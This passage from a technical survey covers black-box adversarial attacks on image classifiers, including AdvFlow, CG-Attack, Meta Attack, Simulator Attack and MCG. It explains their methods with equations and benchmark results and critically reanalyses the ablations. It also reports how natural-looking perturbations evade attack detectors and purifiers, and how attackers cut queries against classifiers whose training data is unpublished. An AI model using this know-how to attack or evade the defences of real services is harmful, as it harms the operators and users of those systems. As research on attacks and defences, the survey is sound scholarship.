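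AdvFlow does best against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, where its success rate is 23 percentage points higher than NAttack's and it uses less than a fifth of the queries. SimBA and Bandits, which rely on hand-designed smoothness, again achieve much of the improvement in success, reaching 47.6% and 50.8%. The target was trained against perturbations of only 4/255, half the size the attacks could use, so AdvFlow's gain might be smaller against a more strongly defended model.

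This comparison leaves out the untrained flow, so it doesn't show how much of the gain on defended models comes from training on images and how much from the flow's structure and the interpolation. Running the untrained flow against the same defended ResNet-50 would answer the question with very little extra work.

### The price of looking natural

Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the extra queries on undefended models to making the perturbations resemble the data. Detectors are less likely to flag the resulting images. The team tested three detectors, which examine a classifier's internal features for signs of an attack. LID estimates how many dimensions the images near a given one occupy. Mahalanobis measures the distance from typical features of each class, and Res-Flow refines this measure with its own flow. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random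 adversarial image as more likely to be adversarial than a random legitimate one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Dataset and detector | NAttack | Untrained flow | Trained flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LID | 78.7% | 84.4% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 99.5% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Res-Flow | 97.9% | 99.4% | 67.0% |
| SVHN, LID | 57.7% | 58.9% | 61.1% |
| SVHN, Mahalanobis | 73.2% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
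| SVHN, Res-Flow | 69.7% | 74.9% | 64.7% |

The benefit was large on CIFAR-10, where detectors did only modestly better than guessing against the trained flow, even though they had been trained on examples from the same attack. The untrained flow was the easiest to detect, so training on images clearly made the difference there. On SVHN the benefit was small, and LID detected the trained flow's images slightly more often than NAttack's.

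These detectors date from 2018 to 2020, and a defender who expects smooth, image-like perturbations could design a better detector. They also inspect only the finished adversarial image. A service that looks for bursts of similar queries would have more chances to notice AdvFlow than NAttack, because AdvFlow sends about four times as many queries on the undefended CIFAR-10 model.

Later tests with purifiers, networks that try to clean an image before classification, suggest a smaller advantage. *Boosting Black-box Attack to Deep Neural Networks with Conditional Diffusion Models* reports that 27.3% of AdvFlow's CIFAR-10 images still fooled the classifier after a diffusion model had cleaned them, compared with 4.9% to 25.5% for the eight other existing attacks it tested. AdvFlow also had the highest rate of the nine against a second purifier, at 44.5%. After ordinary JPEG compression, 46.4%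 of its images still fooled the classifier, compared with 61.0% for RayS.

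## What can be carried over when the surrogate and target differ?

TREMBA used surrogates trained on the same images and labels as its targets. Someone attacking a company's classifier usually can't do this, because the company doesn't publish its training data. Feng and colleagues designed CG-Attack for this situation. They train a normalizing flow on surrogate models to produce perturbations for a given image, then freeze most of it and adjust the rest using the target's responses. When the surrogates and target share training data, more than half of the untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeed on the first query. When the training images and classes differ, CG-Attack still needs the fewest queries on average, but its advantage over Signhunter, which has no learned prior, falls from 72% fewer queries to 19% fewer.

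### Surrogate bias

Feng and colleagues use the term surrogate bias for differences between surrogate and target that can make transferred knowledge misleading. The models may differ in architecture, training images or class labels. In a closed-set attack, the attacker knows the target's training data and can train surrogates on it, while in an open-set attack the attacker doesn't know that data. Feng and colleagues test two open-set cases. In Case 1, the attacker knows the target's classes and collects other images of them. In Case 2, the surrogates' classes also differ from the target's.

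Targeted generators such as TREMBA's cannot be used if the surrogate lacks the class the attacker wants the target model to predict. But an untargeted prior, such as TREMBA's untargeted generator, only has to move an image away from its current class, so it can carry over to a model with different labels.

### A flow that reads the image

AdvFlow's flow models clean images and uses the same mapping for all of them. CG-Attack's flow models perturbations, and its mapping changes with the image. For an image $x$, it turns random noise $z_0$ into a perturbation $\eta$ in two steps:

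$$z=\mu+\sigma\odot z_0,\qquad \eta=g_{x,\phi}(z),\qquad z_0\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

The vectors $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of a Gaussian. The mapping $g_{x,\phi}$ is a conditional flow with 24 steps. Small networks with weights $\phi$ compute the coefficients of each step from the image $x$. In a coupling layer, for example, the scale and shift now depend on $x$ as well as on the copied half of the numbers. The parameters $\theta=(\phi,\mu,\sigma)$ together define a probability distribution $P_\theta(\eta\mid x)$ over perturbations for each image.

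To check that the distribution of perturbations has to depend on the image, Feng and colleagues drew random perturbations for 100 CIFAR-10 images and, for each image, kept 10,000 that fooled a ResNet. Most of these perturbations rarely worked on the other images, so a single distribution for all images would waste many queries.

### Training on random perturbations

The usual way to train a flow is to maximise the likelihood of examples. Here that would take a huge collection of successful perturbations, and finding them is slow even with full access to the surrogates. Feng and colleagues instead define the distribution that the flow should learn directly from the attack loss:

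$$P_E(\eta\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-\lambda L(x+\eta))}{Z(x)}\quad\text{for }\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\text{ and 0 otherwise.}$$

This is an energy model, which assigns higher density to perturbations with lower loss. $L$ is the margin loss averaged over the surrogates, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how sharply the density falls as the loss rises. With $\lambda=20$, the CIFAR-10 setting, raising the loss by 0.1 divides the density by about 7.4. A perturbation that fails is still useful for training because its loss measures how badly it failed, so the model can be trained on random perturbations instead of a collection of successful ones.

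The flow then has to match this distribution. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim P_E}\left[\log\frac{P_E(\eta\mid x)}{P_\theta(\eta\mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero only if the distributions are the same. It becomes large when the flow assigns very little density to perturbations that work, so minimizing it keeps the flow from covering only one kind of successful perturbation.

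Drawing samples from $P_E$ is hard, but drawing them from the flow is easy. Feng and colleagues prove a formula for the gradient that needs only the flow's own samples, $\eta=g_{x,\theta}(z_0)$, where $g_{x,\theta}$ combines the two steps above:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}=-\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z_0}\left[\frac{e^{-\lambda L(x+\eta)}}{P_\theta(\eta\mid x)}\,(\nabla_\theta g_{x,\theta})^{\top}\,\nabla_\eta\big(-\lambda L(x+\eta)-\log P_\theta(\eta\mid x)\big)\right].$$

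The fraction inside the brackets gives more weight to samples that work well but that the flow rarely produces. The last factor pushes each sample towards lower loss and away from regions where the flow already has high density. A flow suits this method because it provides exact values of $P_\theta$. $Z(x)$ is intractable, but it only rescales the gradient for each image, so training omits it. Each step uses 32 random draws and the surrogates' gradients, and sends no queries to the target.

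Feng and colleagues also compared the trained flow with a density estimate built from successful random perturbations. The flow fitted the estimate much better than a Gaussian did. However, the Gaussian came from an NES attack, which searches for one successful perturbation rather than fitting a whole distribution, so the comparison favours the flow.

### What stays fixed and what moves

During the attack, CG-Attack freezes $\phi$ and updates only $\mu$ and $\sigma$. This partial transfer assumes that different classifiers share roughly the same mapping and differ mainly in the Gaussian fed into it. The mean $\mu$ starts at the value learned on the surrogates, and every entry of $\sigma$ starts at 1.

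The search uses a version of CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) that gives each coordinate its own spread. Every round, it draws 20 codes, decodes them into perturbations and queries the target with the resulting images. The new mean is a weighted average of the ten codes with the lowest losses. It widens the search when successive moves of the mean point the same way, and narrows it when they cancel. NAttack instead keeps its spread fixed and uses all the samples.

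A perturbation of two pixel values shows the division of labour. Suppose that for one image the frozen mapping is

$$\eta_1=0.02z_1,\qquad \eta_2=-0.5\eta_1+0.01z_2,$$

and that training on the surrogates ended with $\mu=(1,0)$. The centre of the distribution then decodes to the perturbation (+0.020, −0.010). This small version of the search draws four codes and averages the best two equally. The losses are invented.

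| Code $z$ | Perturbation | Loss on the target | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.5) | (+0.024, −0.007) | 0.9 | No |
| (0.2, 1.0) | (+0.004, +0.008) | 1.5 | No |
| (1.4, −1.5) | (+0.028, −0.029) | 0.5 | Yes |
| (0.6, −0.7) | (+0.012, −0.013) | 0.7 | Yes |

The new mean is (1.0, −1.1), which decodes to (+0.020, −0.021). The target's outputs have confirmed the estimate from the surrogates for the first pixel and strengthened it for the second. The coefficients 0.02, −0.5 and 0.01 don't change during the attack.

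As with AdvFlow, every perturbation has a code, but useful codes take longer to find when the mapping suits the target poorly. If this target responded only to (+0.020, +0.020), the right code would be (1, 3), three standard deviations from the starting mean.

On ImageNet, the flow produces only low-frequency perturbations. It keeps the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves 2,352 numbers for a 224 by 224 colour image.

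### Closed-set results

Feng and colleagues attacked each of four convolutional networks per dataset, using the other three as surrogates. The norm bound was 0.03125 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The figures below are success rates and average queries per successful attack, averaged here over the four targets. The targeted attacks aimed to make the classifier output "airplane".

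| Attack | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAttack | 100%, 792 | 100%, 2,084 | 94%, 1,157 |
| AdvFlow | 99%, 951 | 98%, 996 | 98%, 839 |
| TREMBA | 96%, 114 | 95%, 1,166 | 98%, 262 |
| Signhunter | 98%, 189 | 100%, 1,066 | 100%, 274 |
| CG-Attack | 100%, 53 | 99%, 749 | 99%, 140 |

In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, CG-Attack's median query count was 1 for all four target models. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues drew one perturbation per image from the pretrained flow, and it fooled the target on 74.9% to 92.1% of images. If the first query succeeds as often in the full attack, the remaining images must take about 270 to 370 queries on average, so the low overall averages come mostly from the first query's high success rate.

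The comparison with TREMBA needs some caution. Huang and Zhang reported averages of 8 to 27 queries for untargeted ImageNet attacks at the same norm bound, while TREMBA needed 196 to 332 in this rerun. The rerun used different targets and one fewer surrogate, but a tenfold gap suggests that TREMBA also performed worse than it could have.

The surrogates helped much less in targeted attacks on ImageNet. With "tow truck" as the target class, CG-Attack averaged 3,532 to 4,293 queries, 4% to 14% fewer than Signhunter, but its success rate was slightly lower on every model. TREMBA averaged 3,129 to 5,133 queries, again about ten times what Huang and Zhang had reported for their own target class.

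Adversarially trained targets create a larger mismatch if the surrogates are undefended. Feng and colleagues report that, in this setting, CG-Attack reached 58.5% success with 790 queries on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.1% and 986 for Signhunter. On ImageNet, CG-Attack reached 63.3% with 1,374 queries and Signhunter 60.1% with 1,585. Defended surrogates raised CG-Attack's success rates to 64.3% on CIFAR-10 and 72.1% on ImageNet, while TREMBA reached 56.2% and 51.3% with them. Knowing the type of defence therefore helps CG-Attack too, but the attack can succeed without it.

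### Open-set results

For the open-set tests, Feng and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training set in two and trained the surrogates on one half and the target on the other. In Case 1, both halves contain all ten classes. In Case 2, each half contains five classes, with none shared between them. All the attacks are untargeted, and the table again averages over four targets.

| Attack | Case 1: other images | Case 2: other images and classes |
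|---|---|---|
| NAttack | 99%, 676 | 99%, 730 |
| AdvFlow | 96%, 1,020 | 94%, 1,016 |
| TREMBA | 93%, 184 | 93%, 190 |
| Signhunter | 100%, 162 | 99%, 149 |
| CG-Attack | 99%, 100 | 99%, 121 |

Feng and colleagues emphasise that CG-Attack's success rate hardly falls, but its query count more than doubles, from 53 in the closed-set test to 121 in Case 2. TREMBA's rises by two thirds. The targets don't seem to have become harder, since Signhunter, which uses no surrogate, needs fewer queries than before. CG-Attack's advantage over Signhunter therefore shrinks from 72% fewer queries in the closed-set test to 38% fewer in Case 1 and 19% fewer in Case 2. TREMBA loses its lead over Signhunter.

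Results on a ten-class subset of ImageNet are similar. In Case 1, the figures Feng and colleagues report average 160 queries for CG-Attack and 227 for Signhunter. In Case 2, the averages are 188 and 212. TREMBA averaged 300 queries in Case 1, but it has no usable result for Case 2 because the published row repeats its CIFAR-10 figures exactly, evidently through a copying error.

Open-set surrogates can also help without a flow. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) uses surrogates to choose perturbations that change the classifier's outputs in many ways, and reports that this speeds up black-box attacks even when the surrogates were trained on a different data distribution. Much of the useful knowledge may therefore be about images and convolutional networks in general.

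### How much does partial transfer contribute?

Feng and colleagues varied how much of the flow the attack relearns on each image. They used untargeted closed-set attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Relearned from the target's answers | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9–92.1% | 1 |
| Mean and spread | 99.9–100% | 30–82 |
| Mean, spread and the flow's first layer | 97.2–99.5% | 108–134 |
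| Mean, spread and the whole flow | 82.4–87.5% | 386–528 |

The first row matches the single-draw test exactly, so it appears to allow one query per image, while the others allow up to 10,000. A fairer version of full transfer would leave the distribution unchanged and keep drawing new perturbations from it. That would surely fool more images, but the table doesn't show how many. The gap between the first two rows therefore overstates the value of relearning the Gaussian.

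The medians of 221 to 421 queries in the last row are another oddity. If this version started from the pretrained flow, its first guess should also work on most images, and its median would be one query. Most likely, the relearned layers started without the surrogates' values. If so, the row shows that a flow is hard to learn from a few thousand queries, which is a good reason to transfer it, but not that freezing a transferred flow is better than fine-tuning it.

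In other ablations of CG-Attack, replacing CMA-ES with NES as the search rule raised the average only modestly, from 53 queries to 72, and left the median at one. Using two flow blocks instead of three raised the average to 149. On ImageNet, much of the attack's performance depended on the low-frequency restriction, which is a hand-made prior. Without it, success against ResNet-18 fell from 97.3% to 73.2% and the average rose from 210 queries to 973.

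Feng and colleagues also tested the assumption behind partial transfer, which is that flows trained on the surrogates and on the target learn similar mappings. They trained one flow on each target and another on its surrogates. When both flows were given the same Gaussian, the divergence between them was 48 to 91. Adding noise of at most 1% of the largest parameter value to the flows' weights raised it to between 225 and 387. This is reasonable evidence for the assumption, but only for convolutional networks with the same training data.

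If the mappings agree so well even with the same Gaussian, relearning has little surrogate bias left to correct. Partial transfer should matter most in the open-set and defended tests, but Feng and colleagues didn't run the ablation there. The evidence therefore supports the pretrained flow strongly and the correction step only weakly.

### Targets from other architecture families

All of CG-Attack's original benchmark targets were convolutional networks. A later study by Zheng and colleagues, which shares an author with CG-Attack, ran it and other query attacks against a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and ConvNeXt, as well as ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Most attacks needed more queries per unit of success against ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt than against the two older networks. Plots of the decision boundaries suggest this is partly because the older networks divide the space around an image into many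 fragments, so another class is often close by.

The drop is very clear in the 100-query tests in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, which promotes a rival attack. DeiT is a transformer, like Swin. MambaVision combines transformer layers with state-space layers, which process an image as a sequence.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | DeiT | MambaVision |
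|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 18.6% | 5.8% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 3.4% |
| CG-Attack | 44.0% | 22.2% | 19.5% | 16.3% | 13.4% |

CG-Attack's decline must be at least partly due to the newer models being harder to attack, since AdvFlow, which has no surrogate, declines even more steeply in relative terms. CG-Attack still succeeds more than twice as often as AdvFlow on every target in the table. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents MCG, which is built around a conditional generator that adapts to the target. MCG also falls, from 82.6% on ResNet-50 to 23.8% on Swin.

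Architecture family is a poor guide to which surrogate will work. Zheng and colleagues tested transfer attacks between all 144 pairings of 12 ImageNet models from four families. Adversarial examples transferred well within a family, but also between ConvNeXt, which uses convolutions, and Swin, which uses attention.

Zheng and colleagues propose a better predictor, which they call adversarial divergence. They train CG-Attack's conditional flow on two classifiers and compute a normalised KL divergence between the resulting distributions of perturbations. Pairs with a low divergence had high transfer rates. The measure could help an attacker choose varied surrogates. Cai and colleagues sought similar variety by drawing the 20 surrogates for BASES from different model families. Measuring the divergence to a black-box target is harder, because training the flow requires gradients that the target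 doesn't return. Estimating them would use up the queries that a well-chosen surrogate is supposed to save.

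## Can an attacker learn from past attacks how to query less?

CG-Attack adjusts a pretrained generator to each target, but the generator isn't trained to adjust quickly. In meta-learning, the attacker trains for quick adjustment by practising on many known classifiers or images, so that a few queries are enough to adapt to an unfamiliar target. Du and colleagues used this idea to predict gradients in Meta Attack. Later attacks meta-learn to predict the target's outputs, to generate perturbations, or to choose the next change in a random search.

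Each of these attacks needs fewer queries than the method it builds on, often about half as many. But ablations show that much of this reduction has simpler causes, such as reusing query results within a single attack. Only MCG uses information from earlier attacks on the same target, and that accounts for about a tenth of its reduction in queries.

### Learning a good starting point

Meta-learning assumes a supply of related tasks, each a small learning problem with its own data and loss. The goal is a set of starting parameters $\phi$ from which a few gradient steps give good results on a new task. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, propose a simple method called Reptile. It picks a task, takes $k$ gradient steps on it from $\phi$ to reach new parameters $\tilde\phi$, and then moves the starting point part of the way towards them:

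$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\epsilon(\tilde\phi-\phi).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a step size, not the norm bound. A batch version runs $n$ tasks from the same starting point and averages the moves:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\tilde\phi_i-\phi).$$

With $k=1$, each move is a gradient step on one task, so Reptile is the same as joint training, which minimises the average loss over all tasks. The two methods differ only when each task gets more than one step.

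A model with one parameter, $\phi$, shows the difference. Task 1 has the loss $4.5\phi^2$, which is steep and lowest at 0. Task 2 has the loss $0.5(\phi-10)^2$, which is shallow and lowest at 10. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step covers 90% of the distance to the minimum on task 1 but only 10% on task 2.

| Method | Starting point | Average loss at the start | Average loss after ten steps |
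|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1.0 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Reptile with $k=10$ | 3.9 | 44 | 1.1 |

Reptile starts the model closer to the solution of task 2, where learning is slow, even though this means a worse start on task 1, where the model can recover in a step or two.

Nichol and colleagues demonstrate the same effect with sine waves of random height and shift. The waves average to zero everywhere, so joint training learns a flat line. A network trained with Reptile also initially predicts a roughly flat line, but after 32 gradient steps on ten points from a new wave, it closely reproduces the whole wave. They also prove that, for small steps, Reptile favours parameters at which the gradients from different batches of one task point the same way, so a step that improves the fit on one batch also helps on the next. This is useful to an attacker, who wants answers to early queries to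 improve predictions for later ones.

### Predicting the gradient

In Meta Attack, each known classifier is a task. Du and colleagues compute the gradient of the margin loss for 10,000 training images on several classifiers. They then train a network shaped like an autoencoder to take an image and output a gradient map of the same size. The training loss is the squared error between the predicted and true gradients, and they update the parameters with the batch version of Reptile.

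The attack then works in cycles of five steps on CIFAR-10 and three on tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 64 by 64 pixel photographs:

1. In all but the last step of a cycle, the network predicts the gradient. The attack changes the 500 pixel values with the largest predictions and uses one query to check whether the image now fools the target.
2. In the last step, the attack takes the 500 values that ranked highest in the previous map and measures their gradient by finite differences.
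3. It refits the network to these measurements, and the next cycle uses the refitted network.

Measuring 500 values takes 1,000 queries, while measuring the full gradient of a 64 by 64 colour image takes 24,576. A three-step cycle on tiny-ImageNet uses about 1,003 queries, including the success checks. The same three steps would use more than 73,000 queries with full gradients.

Du and colleagues compared the attack with AutoZOOM, the most query-efficient baseline in most of their tests. The table gives success rates and average queries.

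| Task | AutoZOOM | Meta Attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100%, 2,412 | 100%, 749 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100%, 3,112 | 94%, 1,583 |
| tiny-ImageNet (VGG19), untargeted | 100%, 8,904 | 99%, 3,278 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100%, 9,082 | 93%, 3,667 |
| tiny-ImageNet (VGG19), targeted | 87%, 53,778 | 54%, 11,498 |
| tiny-ImageNet (ResNet34), targeted | 95%, 52,174 | 54%, 12,897 |

Meta Attack cut the query count by 49% to 79%, but it fooled fewer images in every row except MNIST. The trade-off is severe in the targeted tiny-ImageNet attacks. On VGG19, Meta Attack used 79% fewer queries but failed on 46% of the images, compared with 13% for AutoZOOM. If the average query counts leave out failures, as is usual, AutoZOOM's average also includes hard images that Meta Attack failed on. Meta Attack's perturbations were also larger in the targeted CIFAR-10 test, with an average Euclidean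 length of 0.77 against 0.51.

### How good are the predicted gradients?

On tiny-ImageNet, Meta Attack's gradient estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.356 with the true gradient in untargeted attacks. ZOO's estimates reached 0.395, but its attacks used 25,344 queries on average, compared with 3,268 for Meta Attack. A single estimate made from random directions would need about 1,780 directions, or 3,560 queries, to reach a similarity of 0.356, according to the formula for random directions.

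The network may not need to predict gradients very accurately to achieve this. Measuring the gradient exactly at 500 randomly chosen values would already give a cosine of about 0.20, because those values contain about 4% of the squared gradient. To reach 0.356, the 500 values would have to contain 13%. If the reported cosine refers to the values that the attack changes, choosing more sensitive pixels could explain the whole cosine. In targeted attacks, the cosine was only 0.225, hardly better than exact measurements at random pixels, which fits the low success rates.

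Du and colleagues also ran the attack with a randomly initialised network, which learns only from the measurements made during the attack. Averaged over the three datasets, meta-training reduced the number of queries by 30%, raised the success rate by 7% and shortened the perturbations by 16%. If the 30% saving held on each dataset, the untrained version would need about 2,260 queries on CIFAR-10, compared with AutoZOOM's 3,112, and about 4,700 on tiny-ImageNet, compared with 8,904. So more than half of the saving over AutoZOOM seems to come from measuring a few coordinates, refitting and reusing the result, which requires no prior.

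A further test on MNIST shows what kind of training helps:

| Network at the start of the attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-trained on several classifiers | 100% | 1,103 |
| Meta-trained on gradients estimated from queries | 100% | 1,130 |
| Trained on one classifier, without meta-learning | 100% | 1,899 |
| Random | 91.2% | 1,721 |

The first row doesn't match the 749 queries in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why, so only the comparison between rows is useful. Training on a single classifier saved no queries compared with a random start. Estimated gradients worked nearly as well as exact ones, so the attacker doesn't need white-box access to the training classifiers. But full finite differences take 1,568 queries for a 28 by 28 digit, so 10,000 images would take more than 15 million queries per classifier.

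The test changes both the number of classifiers and the training method. In the pseudocode, Meta Attack takes only one gradient step on each classifier before the Reptile update, although the text also allows several. With one step, the method is ordinary joint training. Du and colleagues did not compare Meta Attack with a network trained jointly on the same classifiers, so the benefit may come from using several classifiers rather than from meta-learning.

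The choice of training images matters little. A network trained on the other photo dataset needed about 10% more queries in untargeted attacks than the network trained on tiny-ImageNet itself, but it succeeded more often in targeted attacks on ResNet34 (69% against 54%).

### Meta Attack in later tests

Later comparisons were much less favourable to Meta Attack. In *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Ma, Chen and Yong (2020) attacked four CIFAR-10 classifiers under a Euclidean bound of 4.6. Meta Attack averaged 1,611 to 2,359 queries, while Bandits averaged 66 to 151. Du and colleagues had found the opposite, with 1,583 queries for Meta Attack and 4,491 for Bandits.

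The size of the allowed perturbation probably explains much of this reversal. Perturbations in the original CIFAR-10 test averaged about 0.34 in length, so if both papers scale pixel values the same way, the later bound is more than ten times as large. With this larger bound, Bandits finishes before Meta Attack completes its first measurement. Ma and colleagues also describe Meta Attack as using the 128 largest gradient values, a setting that Du and colleagues chose only for MNIST. If the rerun used this setting on colour images, it may have lowered Meta Attack's success rate.

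Meta Attack also did poorly on full-size ImageNet photographs, where 500 values are 0.3% of the image. Yin and colleagues report that Meta Attack's untargeted attacks took 2,635 to 3,824 queries, while Square Attack took 73 to 211. Meta Attack's targeted attacks succeeded on 10% to 34% of images, while Square Attack succeeded on at least 99%.

### A local copy of the target

Ma and colleagues argue that a small network can't predict a large gradient map accurately. Their Simulator Attack trains a network, the Simulator, to predict the target's logits instead. The underlying attack is Bandits, which compares the loss of two images in every iteration. The attacker makes fewer queries by sending only some of these pairs to the target and the rest to the Simulator.

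The training data come from real attacks. Ma and colleagues ran Bandits against 14 known classifiers for the CIFAR datasets and 16 for tiny-ImageNet. From each attack on an image, they saved 100 query pairs and the logits that the classifier returned. Each saved attack is one task. The Simulator, a ResNet-34, first fits the logits of the first 50 pairs for 12 gradient steps, which changes its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'_i$. Training then adjusts the starting weights to reduce the error on the last 50 pairs:

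$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta'_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the squared error on those later pairs, $K$ is the number of tasks in the batch and $\lambda$ is the learning rate. Unlike Reptile, this update differentiates through the 12 fitting steps. That takes more computation, but it rewards the ability the attack needs, which is to predict later answers from earlier ones. Training one Simulator took 72 hours on a single graphics card.

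During an attack, the first ten pairs go to the target. After that, only every fifth pair does, and each time the Simulator refits to the ten most recent pairs sent to the target. An attack of 50 iterations therefore sends 36 images to the target instead of 100. In a very long attack, the reduction in queries per iteration approaches 80%, but the total reduction is smaller if wrong predictions make the attack take more iterations.

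The table gives success rates and average queries for untargeted attacks, averaged here over the four CIFAR-10 targets.

| Attack | Euclidean bound | Bound on each pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Attack | 99%, 1,883 | 94%, 2,419 |
| Bandits | 100%, 106 | 100%, 640 |
| P-RGF | 100%, 63 | 98%, 587 |
| Simulator Attack | 100%, 56 | 98%, 478 |

The Simulator Attack needed 47% fewer queries than Bandits under the Euclidean bound and 25% fewer under the bound on each pixel value. In Ma and colleagues' tables, the average number of queries falls by at most a factor of about 2.4, though they describe the reduction as several orders of magnitude. P-RGF, which takes its prior from an ordinary surrogate classifier, needs nearly as few queries as the Simulator Attack under the Euclidean bound.

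Most of the improvement remains without any training. On one of the targets, PyramidNet-272, Ma and colleagues replaced the Simulator with networks that had less preparation. Every version of the attack succeeded on every image.

| Local network | Average queries | Most queries on any image |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain Bandits) | 151 | not reported |
| Untrained ResNet-34 | 105 | 1,470 |
| Trained on the saved attacks without meta-learning | 102 | 1,374 |
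| Meta-trained Simulator | 92 | 834 |

The untrained network accounts for 46 of the 59 queries saved. It seems unlikely that a random network becomes a good model of the target after fitting 20 images. A simpler explanation is that the attack moves the image at every iteration, including those that use the local network's output instead of querying the target. Bandits carries its gradient estimate from step to step, so the attack can take several steps along the same estimate while querying the target for only one of them. A version of Bandits that repeats its steps without any local network would test this. Meta-training does help on hard images, since it nearly halves the maximum number of queries while leaving the median at 52.

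For targeted attacks, the attacker has to query the target more often. Against a 40-layer Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, sending every third pair to the target gave 92.6% success with an average of 1,552 queries. Sending every fifth pair reduced the average to 1,211 queries but lowered the success rate to 83.9%. Bandits reached 91.5% with 2,436 queries, so sending every third pair took about a third fewer queries and had a slightly higher success rate.

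### Remembering earlier attacks on the same target

Meta Attack and the Simulator Attack refit their networks while attacking a single image. MCG (meta conditional generator), by Yin and colleagues, also learns from one image to the next. Its generator is a conditional flow like CG-Attack's, and *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* describes MCG as an extension of CG-Attack.

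Yin and colleagues first train the flow to imitate perturbations that projected gradient descent found on a surrogate. They then train it further with Reptile, treating each image as a task. For each image in a batch of 16, they update the flow for four steps to lower the surrogate's margin loss, then move the starting parameters towards the average of the 16 results.

For each new image, the attack then works as follows:

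1. The attacker refits the last three layers of the surrogate to reproduce the target's logits for earlier images and their adversarial versions.
2. The generator adapts to the new image, using gradients from the refitted surrogate.
3. The generator's perturbation becomes the starting point for an ordinary query attack, such as Square Attack. The attacker saves the target's logits for the next refit.

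Only the last step uses queries to search for a perturbation. The first step also uses one query, to get the target model's output on the new, unmodified image. The published query counts seem to exclude this one, since many of the medians are exactly 1.

Because MCG only supplies a starting point, it works with many attacks. For two of them, the table gives the mean of the average query counts on four targets per dataset. The surrogate was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

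| Attack | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 249 | 589 | 126 | 1,420 |
| Square Attack with MCG | 44 | 106 | 60 | 1,047 |
| CG-Attack | 233 | 947 | 256 | 2,559 |
| CG-Attack with MCG | 141 | 569 | 171 | 2,527 |

MCG cut Square Attack's queries by about 82% on CIFAR-10, but by only 26% in targeted attacks on ImageNet, where it hardly helped CG-Attack. CG-Attack also used far more queries here than the 53 that Feng and colleagues reported for untargeted CIFAR-10 attacks, probably because it had one surrogate instead of three. The ImageNet test covered only ten classes, and the generator was trained on images of those same ten. An attacker who doesn't know which classes will come up might gain less.

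When the surrogate had been trained on CIFAR-10 and the target on CIFAR-100, adding MCG to Square Attack cut the average number of queries for untargeted attacks from 154 to 75. That is a reduction of about half, compared with about four fifths on CIFAR-10.

### How much does the memory contribute?

Yin and colleagues built MCG in stages and measured how often its first perturbation fooled the target. The table shows results for untargeted attacks on ResNet-18 with ImageNet photographs, using Square Attack for the search.

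| Source of the first perturbation | First-query success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack's own stripes | not reported | 72.8 |
| Flow that imitates the surrogate's perturbations | 35.2% | 48.6 |
| Meta-trained generator, fixed surrogate | 57.9% | 35.3 |
| Meta-trained generator, surrogate refitted from earlier attacks | 60.1% | 31.7 |

Of the 41 queries saved, the imitating flow accounts for 24, meta-training for 13, and refitting the surrogate from earlier attacks for fewer than 4. On VGG-16, refitting likewise accounts for 9% of the total saving.

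The first perturbation from the imitating flow is about as effective as the perturbations it learned from, which transferred to ResNet-18 on 35.5% of images. Meta-training raised the first-query success rate to 56.8% even without adapting the generator to the new image. Adaptation added only about one percentage point, although meta-training is supposed to make it effective. Meta-training probably helps because it trains the generator to fool the surrogate across many images, rather than to copy perturbations made for one image at a time. But Yin and colleagues did not test a generator trained on the same loss without Reptile.

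The memory may become more useful as it grows. The average combines the first attacks, when the attacker has no history, with those made after hundreds of images. Separate figures for early and late attacks would show whether the attacker needs steadily fewer queries per image during a long campaign against one target.

Fu, Sun and Wang (2022), in *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Meta Learning*, use what images have in common more directly, by meta-learning a single starting perturbation for all images with the same target label. On surrogate models, they adapt this perturbation to one batch of images, then update the original so that the adapted version has a lower loss on another batch. Against VGG13 on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 600 queries, the attack succeeded on 96.3% of images and averaged 130 queries. The same search starting from a random perturbation of equal size succeeded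 on 88.4% and averaged 240 queries. The test used only 900 images and one target label, but it suggests that a shared starting perturbation can save queries even though most random perturbations that fool a model on one image fail on others.

### Learning how to propose changes

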